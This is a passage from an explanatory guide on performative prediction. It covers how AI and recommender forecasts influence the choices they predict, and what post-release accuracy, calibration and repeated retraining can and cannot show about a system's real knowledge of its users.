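In Study 1, 41 percent of players took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In Study 2, the figures were 42 to 45 percent with an AI and 15.3 percent with a random generator. Some players in Study 2 first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about their attitudes to risk and luck, and was instructed to finish by saying it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable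 difference, so merely mentioning an AI prediction was enough to shift choices.

The effect isn't specific to AI. In Study 3, 303 people read stories with the same structure. In one, a job applicant is waiting to hear from a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided, and the applicant must choose whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, people made the choice equivalent to one-boxing in 10.6 percent of cases with no predictor, 26.7 percent with an AI predictor and 36.6 percent with a human expert. These choices were hypothetical, but the situation is familiar, and people who know they are being evaluated may act like the kind of person who gets the offer.

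Naito and Shirado attribute their results to a shift towards evidential reasoning. The players' own estimates of the AI's accuracy only partly fit this explanation. If the AI is right with probability p, a player who reasons evidentially expects 3p dollars from one-boxing and 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars from two-boxing, so one-boxing is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. In Study 2, players on average thought the AI would be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, just below that threshold. One-boxers' estimates weren't significantly higher than two-boxers'.

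Some one-boxers were trying to outwit the system. "I tried to do the opposite that the AI could predict," one wrote. This player expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and so took only Box B, although the box would have been empty if the AI had made that prediction. The experiments show that people choose differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice, but not that they follow the prediction, which they couldn't see.

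This influence can make a forecast more or less accurate, depending on which choice it predicts. In Study 2, a system that always predicted one-boxing would have been right about 15 percent of the time among players who thought a random generator was making the prediction, and over 40 percent of the time among those who thought an AI was. A system that always predicted two-boxing would have gone from being right about 85 percent of the time to under 60 percent. One sign of this route is that choices change when people are told that a prediction exists but not what it is.

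### Whether the forecasts in the game fulfilled themselves

Players in the first three studies chose before learning any prediction. In Study 4, 201 new participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance, always one-boxing for 100 players and always two-boxing for the other 101. Over the five rounds, the share of correct predictions across both groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado say this is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

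A simpler explanation is that players learned to avoid an empty box without giving the AI any special authority. When the AI always predicted two-boxing, Box B was always empty. Players who took only Box B won nothing and saw why, and they could win $1 in the next round by taking both boxes. By the last round, the share of one-boxers in this group had fallen to 30.6 percent.

In the other group, Box B always contained $3, so one-boxers won $3 and two-boxers won $4. If predictions drew people towards them, one-boxing should have become more common in this group, but it stayed flat. The accuracy figures imply that it was about 49 percent in the last round. Both groups' results would occur if players kept a choice that paid well and dropped one that paid nothing, because they would mostly stay put when Box B was full and switch to two-boxing when it was empty. So the pattern fits learning from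 payoffs better than a pull towards the prediction.

Players in this group hadn't fully worked out the game, though. Anyone who realised that Box B was always full should have taken both boxes, which would have made the AI's predictions less accurate.

Study 4 had no group that faced the same boxes without a predictor. Naito and Shirado explain that a random generator couldn't have given the same result every round unless they deceived the players. They could avoid the deception by tossing a coin once, before the first round, to decide what Box B contains in all five. If one-boxing then fell just as much when the box was empty, the AI's prediction would not be needed to explain the fall.

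The researchers also point out that 30.6 percent is still twice the 15.3 percent who one-boxed with a random generator in Study 2. This suggests that belief in an AI predictor kept some influence after repeated feedback. But the two figures come from separate experiments, and the players in Study 2 chose only once.

Players' estimates of the AI's accuracy averaged about 58 percent throughout. According to the study's statistical model, estimates rose by about one point per round among players whom the AI always expected to two-box, and fell by slightly more among the others. Players who saw the predictions come true more often trusted the system more, even though their own changes in behaviour had made the predictions more accurate.

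In Study 4, the forecast also determined what each choice paid, which could influence people whether or not they believed in the forecaster. Similarly, a shop could predict that a customer will buy a coat and send a discount code because of that prediction. The customer may then buy the coat because it is cheaper, without knowing about the forecast. A sign that incentives are influencing people is that they follow the price or reward even when nobody mentions a prediction.

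### When the forecast pushes people away

The same routes can make a forecast less likely to come true. MovieLens users in the 2003 experiments shifted their ratings towards skewed predictions, but were also less satisfied when the system's predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, told innovations-report that a system that lies can gain some influence at first but loses trust in the long term. A company that measures only the first weeks of a new display could therefore overestimate how long the effect will last.

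Labels can cause resentment too. In an experiment described by UCLA Anderson Review, nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of Band-Aid ads on a scale from 1 to 9. They gave an average of 6.24 when they heard that the ad targeted only Black consumers, with designs the advertiser thought they would like, and 6.99 when they heard that it was for a general audience. Such feelings can reduce clicks and intentions to buy, according to the same article. An ad based on a correct guess about someone's tastes could therefore put that person off buying the product.

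Averages can hide this resistance. In the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, the correlation between the distortion of the forecast and the change in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people. At least one person tended to move away from the displayed scores, though with 40 jokes each, a weak negative correlation could be chance. If half of users followed the forecasts and half defied them, the average effect could be close to zero even though the forecasts influenced everyone. An assessor should ask for the spread of effects across people as well as the average.

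Boredom, unlike resistance, doesn't require people to notice the forecast. Ana might enjoy a song once a week but get sick of it if the service plays it every evening. The forecast that she would like the song was right when the service made it, but became wrong because the service acted on it too often. Hiding the fact that the song is a recommendation should reduce resistance but not boredom, which should fade after a break from the song.

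### A checklist of routes

A forecast can influence a person in several ways at once. An AI assistant that tells Ana "knowing you, you'd love this one" exposes her to the item, recommends it, labels her and reminds her that it is predicting her. Hiding scores and explanations does not remove the effects of exposure, payoffs and boredom, because these can influence people who don't know a forecast exists. The assessor can go through the following list for each place where the system's output reaches people.

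| Route | When it can operate | Sign that it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The forecast decides what people see, or where | People choose equally rated items less often when the system holds them back |
| Information | People know the system picked the item and are unsure about it | They look the item up or change what they expect of it |
| Displayed score | People see a score before they rate or buy | Ratings or offers change when the score disappears |
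| Label | People think the system inferred something plausible about them | They describe themselves differently and make matching choices elsewhere |
| Awareness of prediction | People believe a system has predicted their choice | Choices change when somebody mentions a prediction without revealing it |
| Changed payoff | The forecast decides a price, offer or reward | Choices follow the payoff even when nobody mentions a forecast |
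| Resistance | People notice the forecast and distrust or resent it | They avoid an item when the system says it chose it for them, but not otherwise |
| Boredom | The system keeps repeating similar items | Interest falls with repetition and recovers after a break |

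## Work out what accuracy after release can prove

Suppose a music service forecasts which of ten albums each of 100 listeners will play this evening, and puts that album at the top of the listener's screen. The forecast is correct for 80 of them. The assessor has traced how the forecasts could have influenced listeners, and so knows that some may have played the album because of the forecast. How much the 80 correct forecasts can prove depends on how many did.

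Let s be the share of listeners who play whatever the service forecasts, and let a be the forecasts' accuracy on uninfluenced choices. Listeners who don't follow the forecast play what they would have played anyway. The service is then right about every follower and about a fraction a of everyone else, so its observed accuracy is

A = s + (1 − s)a

If nobody follows the forecasts, a must be 0.8 for the service to score 0.8. If half the listeners follow them, a only has to be 0.6, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If seven in nine follow them, the service can pick albums at random and still score 0.8.

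| Share who follow (s) | Accuracy on uninfluenced choices (a) | Observed accuracy (A) | Correct forecasts per 100 that needed the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 7 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 70 |

The last column is smaller than the number of followers because some followers would have played the forecast album anyway. With s at 0.5 and a at 0.6, there are 50 followers, but 30 of them were already going to play the forecast album, so the forecast changed only 20 choices. In general, the share of choices that the forecasts change is s(1 − a), which is easy to confuse with s. If an experiment finds that the forecasts changed 20 percent of choices, the assessor should subtract 0.2 from 0.8 to get 0.6. Putting 0.2 into the formula as s would wrongly give 0.75.

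### Recovering accuracy on uninfluenced choices

An assessor who has an estimate of s can solve the formula for a:

a = (A − s) / (1 − s)

This assumes that whether people follow a forecast is unrelated to whether it was right about them. The assumption matters because only the people who don't follow provide information about a. In the example with 50 followers, the service was right about 30 of the 50 other listeners, and using the formula means assuming that the service would have done equally well on the followers.

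If people follow the service because it has usually got their taste right, its forecasts might have matched 45 of the followers' 50 uninfluenced choices. The true a would then be 0.75, and the formula's 0.6 would be too low. But if the followers are people with no firm idea of what they want to hear, the forecasts might have matched only 15. The true a would then be 0.45, and 0.6 would be too high. The second error is more worrying, because people without settled tastes are probably both easier to lead and harder to forecast.

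Without the assumption, the assessor can still put limits on a. The forecasts might have been right about every follower or about none, so a lies between A − s and A, which is between 0.3 and 0.8 in the example. If a further share r of listeners avoid whatever the service forecasts, the upper limit rises to A + r, because the service may have been right about them before it acted.

The estimate of a also becomes less reliable as influence grows, because any error in measuring A is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). The error doubles when half the listeners follow and becomes 4.5 times as large when seven in nine do.

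*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trade-off in whether trial results carry over to a wider population. In its example, a company tests a navigation model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. The paper proves limits on how large the model's error could be after the wider release. These limits depend on the number of drivers in the trial and on the fraction who changed their route because of the forecasts, which corresponds to the share of changed choices above, not to s. In the worst case, the drivers in the trial fulfil the forecasts and the wider population defies them, so the model does well in the trial but fails after the wider release.

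Rodemann and colleagues also applied their results to German employment records, in a setting where forecasts of long-term unemployment determine who gets job training. The guarantee became weaker as more people got training because of the forecasts. A company whose forecasts greatly change what its users choose therefore has weaker evidence that it has learned about them.

### Weighing knowledge against steering

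The formula shows that different services can earn the same score. Probability theory shows what an assessor should conclude from that score. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing some evidence are

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if the service knows) / P(evidence if the service steers)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Let "knows" mean that a is 0.8 and nobody follows the forecast, and let "steers" mean that a is 0.6 and half the listeners follow it. Under either explanation, each forecast has an 80 percent chance of being right. Any record of hits and misses is therefore equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An assessor who thought beforehand that steering was twice as likely as knowing should still think so, whether the record contains 80 correct forecasts out of 100 or 800,000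 out of a million.

The record does count against other explanations. One alternative to a service that knows, with an a of 0.8, is a weaker service with an a of 0.6 and no followers. If the listeners choose independently of each other, 80 correct forecasts out of 100 favour the first service by about 9,400 to 1. So the assessor can be nearly certain that the service is forecasting well, changing what people choose, or doing a bit of both.

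High accuracy can be evidence of steering when people's choices are hard to predict. Suppose listeners' tastes are so changeable that no forecaster could correctly predict more than 70 percent of their uninfluenced choices. If a service scores 95 percent, some of that accuracy must come from its influence, or from luck if the record is short.

The sociologist Michael Biggs draws the same contrast in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, using the example of a teacher who correctly expects a student to do well. In what Biggs calls an inductively derived prophecy, the teacher has noticed real ability. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the expectation leads the teacher to teach better, which produces the result. Everyone in the classroom sees the same events in the same order in both cases. The cases differ only in what would have happened if the teacher had expected mediocre work. Biggs adds that mistaking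 one for the other is not unreasonable, because beliefs that follow the facts are common.

A model's accuracy on old data, from before anyone acted on its forecasts, is useful evidence about behaviour under the old conditions, but it doesn't show why the model is accurate now. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects, and decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die even sooner without it. The gap in survival between them and patients with slower-growing tumours widens, and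 the model separates the two groups better than it did before.

Accuracy could have risen just as much if the model had helped patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, and the treatment helped the patients it now selected, the gap would also have widened, but because some patients were living longer. To tell the cases apart, an assessor has to know what the hospital did before it had the model, which the accuracy figures don't show.

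### Why a public forecast can come true

A forecaster can steer people without skill or bad intentions, because some public forecast will come true whatever people would have done without it. Herbert Simon proved this for elections in 1954, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved it for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

Let p be the share of subscribers that a video service forecasts will watch a film, and let R(p) be the share who watch it after the service acts on that forecast. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The theorem requires R to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

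Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple proof for a single number. When p is 0, the difference R(p) − p can't be negative, because the share who watch can't be less than zero. When p is 1, it can't be positive, because the share can't be more than one. A continuous difference must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the forecast equals the outcome. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the more general Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the last step.

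For example, suppose R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40 percent comes true, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But two different situations could produce this response. In one, 20 percent of subscribers would watch the film without any forecast, and the service promotes it more the higher its forecast. In the other, 40 percent would watch without any forecast, and the service hides films with low forecasts and promotes films with high ones. The forecast of 40 percent is correct in both situations, but it matches the share who would watch without any forecast only in the second.

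There may also be more than one forecast that would come true. If R(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which might describe a film that people watch only if they expect others to, forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent are each correct once the service acts on them. The accuracy of whichever one it picks therefore shows very little about its subscribers' taste in films.

When R jumps, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Infections are therefore few whenever the forecast is above one half and many otherwise. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds a different obstacle in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty.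 A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The Covid forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Policymakers can act on these without making either one wrong. Conditional forecasts would help with recommendations too. A service could forecast that a person has a 10 percent chance of watching a documentary if it appears in the middle of the catalogue and a 40 percent chance if it appears at the top of the screen. The difference is how much of the viewing the service expects to cause by moving the documentary to the top. An assessor can check both numbers if the service sometimes uses each position for similar people.

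### Stable models and optimal models

The 1954 theorem concerns one forecast of one quantity. A recommender makes a different forecast for each person, and its designers choose among models by average error. The theory of performative prediction handles this with a distribution map, D(θ), which represents the data that result from releasing a model with settings θ. The map doesn't specify how the model influences the data, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that it is general enough to cover both attacks on a model and the delayed effects of fairness rules in lending.

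Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own release produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower error on the data that results from releasing the model. It is performatively optimal if no alternative has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that would result from its own release. If forecasts had no influence, the data would be the same whichever model was released, and the two definitions would be equivalent.

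Suppose that, in the documentary example, one model forecasts 40 percent and the service promotes the film, while another forecasts 10 percent and the service doesn't. If the subscribers can't be told apart, each model makes the best possible forecast for its own data, so both are stable. But an outcome with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), so the first model has an average squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the second has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the service chose between them by this error alone, it would use the second model and not promote the film, because viewing is easier to forecast when few people watch.

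Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A company can check for stability by collecting data after release, fitting the best alternative model to those data and seeing whether it does better. It can't check for optimality this way, because the data don't show what would have happened if it had released a different model. So when a company reports that no alternative beat its model on last month's data, it has shown at most that its model is stable. Repeated retraining often leads to a stable model.

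Performative risk also provides a more general version of the distinction between knowing and steering. Let φ be the model that produced the current data, and let θ be a candidate to replace it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the candidate's performative risk into two terms:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The learning term, before the brackets, is the candidate's error on current behaviour. The steering term, in brackets, is how much that error changes once the candidate's release has altered behaviour. The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, because it adds the learning term and then subtracts it. It is useful because it separates two ways of reaching a low total.

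The split depends on the choice of φ. A company will usually choose the model it already uses, but an assessor asking about uninfluenced choices should take D(φ) to be behaviour when nobody acts on a forecast. The formula for A is then a special case of the split. If each wrong forecast counts as an error of 1, the learning term is 1 − a and the steering term is −s(1 − a). The music service with an a of 0.6 and 50 followers has a learning term of 0.4 and a steering term of −0.2, which add up to its error rate of 0.2. The service with an a of 0.8 and no followers has the same error rate, with a learning term of 0.2 and a steering term of 0.

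### Two forecasters who know nothing about anyone

An example by Perdomo takes steering almost as far as it can go. A forecaster has no information that distinguishes one person from another, and gives everyone the same forecast p of the chance that they will do something, such as play an album. The true chance then depends on the forecast:

- If p is at most 0.5, the chance is p + 0.01.
- If p is above 0.5, the chance is p − 0.01.

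A forecaster who says 1 is therefore right about 99 percent of people. The squared error is 0 for those who play the album and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.01. A forecaster who says 0.5 is off by 0.5 for everyone, whatever they do, so the average squared error is 0.25, which is about as bad as any forecast in this example can be.

Suppose a service that has been forecasting 0.5 moves to 1. Under the old forecast, 51 percent of people played the album and 49 percent didn't. On that data, a forecast of 1 has an average squared error of 0.49, which is the learning term. After release, its error falls to 0.01, but only because the forecast changes what people do. The steering term is this change in error, 0.01 − 0.49 = −0.48. An engineer who tested the new forecast on the old log would reject it, because its error there is nearly twice the old forecast's.

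Forecasting 0 works just as well. Only 1 percent of people then play the album, and the squared error is again 0.01. Two services could forecast opposite behaviour for the same group of people and each be right 99 percent of the time. Their forecasts can't both match what those people would have done anyway, and neither service has any information about them.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem. No single forecast in the example is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome always lands 0.01 away from it. But the forecaster can toss a coin to choose between forecasting 0.5 and forecasting a tiny bit more. After a forecast of 0.5, people play the album slightly more often than forecast, and after the higher one, they play it slightly less often. These errors cancel, so the average forecast matches the average outcome.

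Perdomo then allows much stricter tests. A test assigns a weight to every possible forecast and checks whether the weighted errors average to zero. If the weights change continuously, two forecasts that are almost equal get almost the same weight, so the errors still nearly cancel. The forecaster can pass every such test to any required precision by bringing the two forecasts closer together. A test with a sharp cut-off at exactly 0.5 would detect the trick but find an error of only 0.01.

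Meanwhile, the forecasts don't help predict which people will play the album. About half of them play it, so the variance of the outcome is about 0.25. The squared error of the forecasts is also about 0.25, so they explain none of the variance. In the documentary example, an engineer could at least have learned the group's viewing rate under the current ranking. Here, even the group's rate is close to 50 percent only because the forecaster chose to forecast 50 percent.

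Perdomo also proves that forecasters can always achieve this kind of calibration, without any continuity condition and without knowing how forecasts affect people. To make each new forecast, one of his methods adds up the past errors for each candidate forecast, giving more weight to similar cases, and picks a candidate for which the errors balance. Later outcomes then can't keep pushing the errors in the same direction. After n rounds, the final forecaster uses a randomly chosen earlier rule for each forecast, and its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

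He shows that, for outcomes that either happen or don't, a forecaster who passes the right calibration tests is also stable under squared error. Calibration after release therefore proves less than it seems to. It may show only that no model in some comparison class would do better on the current data, even though a different forecast would have produced quite different data.

His example needs people to follow the forecast almost completely, which is hardly realistic. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, show that weaker influence can have a similar effect. They use the fact that, when an outcome has a true chance q, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

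(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster can reduce the first part by forecasting q correctly and the second part by making the outcome more certain. Suppose that 60 percent of people would play an album without a forecast, and that the chance after release is the average of 0.6 and the forecast. A forecast of 0.6 is exactly right and has an error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.8, so it is wrong by 0.2, but it has a lower error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. In the model of Tsoy and colleagues, the most extreme forecast is best whenever the forecast counts for at least half of the new chance. When it counts for less, the best forecast usually still exaggerates, but by a smaller amount.

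Calibration does better than squared error in this case. A forecast of 0.6 is the only one that matches its own outcome, and it is also the correct figure for uninfluenced choices. An assessor can't rely on this in general, because a forecast that triggers a promotion may only ever increase viewing. Still, this makes calibration more useful when the assessor knows how the forecast influences choices.

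### When accuracy is good evidence again

None of this is a reason to dismiss accurate forecasts in general. If the forecast is private, s is 0 and A equals a, so the assessor only needs to check that nothing else acted on the same guess. For example, if a company keeps a new model private but scores it on people using the old one, the new model may get credit for predicting choices the old one caused.

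Accuracy is also good evidence when a public forecast has little influence. The limits given above for a need no assumption about who follows. If the observed accuracy is 0.8, and at most 2 percent of people follow the forecasts and at most 2 percent avoid them, then a must lie between 0.78 and 0.82. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a similar result for performative risk. Under suitable conditions on how the error is measured, a firm that switches from the model that best fits the current data to the performatively optimal one can gain at most a constant times its performative power. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that the firm could cause, so a firm with none can achieve accuracy only by learning.

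When a choice is rare, even a small influence can account for most of a forecast's hits. In the MovieLens experiment, the site's promotion raised the share of films watched by only 2 percentage points. If each recommendation counts as a forecast that the user will watch the film, s is about 0.02. Yet most viewings of recommended films depended on the influence, because people rarely watched any particular film without it. For rare choices, an assessor should compare s with the hit rate as well as with zero.

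A company's records can suggest that the influence was small if they show that the model was well calibrated both on historical data and after release. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has made no difference to outcomes. They count this against the model, since a hospital wants its decisions to help. But the same pattern is reassuring for an assessor who wants to know whether the forecasts were right about uninfluenced choices, as long as no earlier version of the model had shaped the historical data. Calibration is still an average over people with the same forecast, so some of them may have moved towards the forecast while others moved away.

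Research on teachers suggests that a public forecast can influence outcomes and still be accurate mostly because of what the forecaster knew. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) reviews studies that compared teachers' expectations early in the year with pupils' achievement at the end of it. The studies controlled for earlier achievement, and often for motivation and background. Jussim concludes that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the teachers' success in predicting achievement came from judging pupils accurately, and the rest from self-fulfilling prophecies. The share from accurate judgment could be higher, because if a teacher noticed something about a pupil that the controls missed, this method would count it as influence.

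For grades, only about half the share came from accuracy. Teachers award the grades, so their expectations can affect the marking as well as the pupil. A company that decides what counts as a view or a successful recommendation can similarly influence its own results, so an assessor should prefer an outcome that someone else measures.

The effects behind these averages also differ greatly between pupils. According to Biggs, data from Michigan schools imply that moving from a teacher's lowest expectation to the highest would raise an African American student's grade from a C to a B+, a much larger effect than for students in general. Jussim reports some of the largest effects among pupils from poorer families and those with a history of low achievement. Similarly, a recommender could have a small s across all its users but a large one among newcomers or people exploring an unfamiliar genre,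 so the assessor needs s for the people the accuracy claim covers.

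## Check what retraining on influenced choices has done

The calculations so far mostly apply to a system that its owner releases once and never updates. In practice, engineers release a model, log what people choose while it is running, train a new model on the log and release that one. If the old model influenced people's choices, the new model learns from that influence and then adds its own. An assessor therefore needs to know how repeated retraining has changed the forecasts.

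### How retraining settles down

In the earlier film example, more subscribers watch the film the more the service promotes it. A forecast of p leads a share 0.2 + 0.5p to watch, and 20 percent would watch without any promotion. The first model learns from data collected before the service promoted anything, so it forecasts 20 percent, which is exactly right about uninfluenced choices. Each later model forecasts the share that watched under the previous model.

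| Round | Forecast | Share who watch | Forecast's error on the new log | Forecast's error on uninfluenced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.75% | 1.25 points | 17.5 points |
| Limit | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 20 points |

Each round of retraining improves the model by the company's own measure but makes it worse at forecasting what subscribers would do without it. Its final forecast is twice as high as it should be.

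Researchers call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. In the notation used earlier, each new model is the one with the lowest error on the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

The standard theorem, as Kehrenberg and colleagues state it, says that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the model changes. The condition requires people to respond weakly enough to a change in the model that each correction is smaller than the last. For the film, with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds and the remaining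 gap halves each round.

Convergence means that the model now fits the behaviour it helps produce, but it may still be wrong about anything else.

The guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails. The 2020 paper that founded the field proved that strong convexity is necessary for it, however weakly people respond. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is at most one half and 0 whenever it is higher. If the first model forecasts 0, the outcome is 1, so the next model forecasts 1 and the outcome is 0, and retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever. Such jumps occur in practice when a decision depends on a cutoff. Wisconsin's public schools, for instance, step in to help pupils whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff, and pupils'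 actual chances of graduating jump at that point.

Farina and Perdomo found a way around the problem without assuming anything about how people respond. Instead of using the latest model, the company chooses at random among all the models that a suitable procedure has produced. With squared error, training each model on all past data is one such procedure. In the example, the forecasts then run 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching one half. The mixture of models is stable, meaning that no single alternative would do noticeably better on the combined data. This helps engineers who want to avoid a runaway loop, but it makes stability even weaker evidence of knowledge, because a company can reach stability however its users behave.

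*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if the model leaves at least a fraction α of the data unaffected, the condition loosens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), so retraining can settle even when people respond more strongly. Unaffected data can also pull the result towards what people would choose without the forecast. If half the training data for the film came from subscribers whom the forecast hadn't affected, the forecasts would settle at about 27 percent instead of 40.

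### When tastes stay fixed but behaviour doesn't

The theorem assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data. But what Ana heard last month and what the service recorded about her may both affect what she plays today. Researchers have explored such effects mainly by simulation, and their results depend heavily on what they assume about users.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. The users had a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy each item, and they favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to seem about six times as appealing as the top one to be chosen instead. They compared several kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one based on each user's true enjoyment.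 To measure how similar two users' histories were, they divided the number of items both users had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

When a recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. When it was retrained every round, their choices became steadily more alike without users enjoying them more, and this happened with every recommender except the random one. Users who enjoyed their choices less tended to have histories closer to those of their nearest neighbours, so an average across users could hide those for whom the system worked worst.

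Tastes can also appear to change in a log when nothing in the simulation could change them. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with a million real film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users picked a film from their recommendations, favouring higher-ranked films, and the system added it to their profiles. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in the profiles moved further from the original mix. The researchers stress that the system's representation of people's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. The shift was larger for women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, and the genres in their profiles moved towards those of the majority.

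### When clicks change tastes

Other models assume that reacting to an item changes how much a person likes it. In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it a little, and ignoring it lowers that interest. Suppose an interest of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a click and an interest of 1 means 73 percent. At 1, the user clicks far more often than not, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. Below 0, the opposite happens. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, interest in any item the system never stops showing eventually becomes extreme.

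Their simulations compared ways of choosing which items to show users. A system that knew a user's current interests perfectly, and always showed the five items of highest interest, pushed those interests to extremes faster than two algorithms that had to learn them by trying different items. Random recommendations were the slowest to do this, but they only delayed it. An assessor therefore can't take a system's accuracy about current interests as evidence that it hasn't changed them.

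The main remedy in this model is to limit how often each item appears, which requires a steady supply of new items. Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so whether a user likes one electronic track doesn't help predict whether they will like another. They also set no upper limit on interest, which makes runaway growth much easier to prove.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied a more realistic recommender, which describes users and items by lists of numbers and uses what it learns about one item to predict responses to similar ones. They assume that people like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. At the medium level of user sensitivity in their simulations, an item that the system gives a 62 percent chance of pleasing Ana has a real chance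 of 79 percent. If the system corrects its forecast to 79 percent, the real chance rises to about 85 percent. The forecast for this item stays too low however often the system is retrained, and Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's description of the user keeps growing more extreme.

This result depends on the unusual assumption that a user's real preference is always tied to the system's current score. Under that assumption, the system can't be badly wrong about anyone, and users have no separate taste to return to. The model shows what follows if people's tastes move with the forecasts, but not whether they do.

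Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment at Facebook, with about 37,000 people in each group. All had been getting many videos with borderline nudity, which on average made up more than a quarter of their videos over a week. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for the treatment group. That group saw fewer of them as time passed, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. The result suggests that the system had been showing these people more borderline videos than suited them. It gives little support to the idea that the system had also given them a strong taste for such videos, because cutting back would then probably have reduced interactions.

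For judging accuracy, the most striking result comes from Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Each time people get an item they like, their taste turns towards it, and each time they get one they dislike, it turns away. If p is the taste, q the item and η the size of the step, the new taste points in the direction

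p + η(p · q)q

where p · q is the affinity. Suppose Ana's affinity for a track is only 0.2 and η is 0.1. If the service plays her nothing else, her affinity reaches 0.47 after 10 plays, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. The service could forecast from the start that she would come to love the track, and be right, although all it knew was that she didn't dislike it. Any other track she mildly liked would have done as well.

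Dean and Morgenstern conclude that high ratings are an almost trivial goal for a recommender when tastes follow its recommendations. They therefore ask whether a recommender could keep tastes unchanged, and show that it can come close by mixing items whose effects on tastes cancel out, provided the catalogue is varied enough. So large shifts in taste aren't inevitable, even if tastes do follow recommendations.

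### When users get bored or push back

Boredom reverses the loop by reducing how long people watch later videos. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span. After each video, the attention span halves and then rises by that video's quality. If it starts at 4 and every video has a quality of 1, watch times are 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2. A forecast based on the first video would be twice the eventual watch time.

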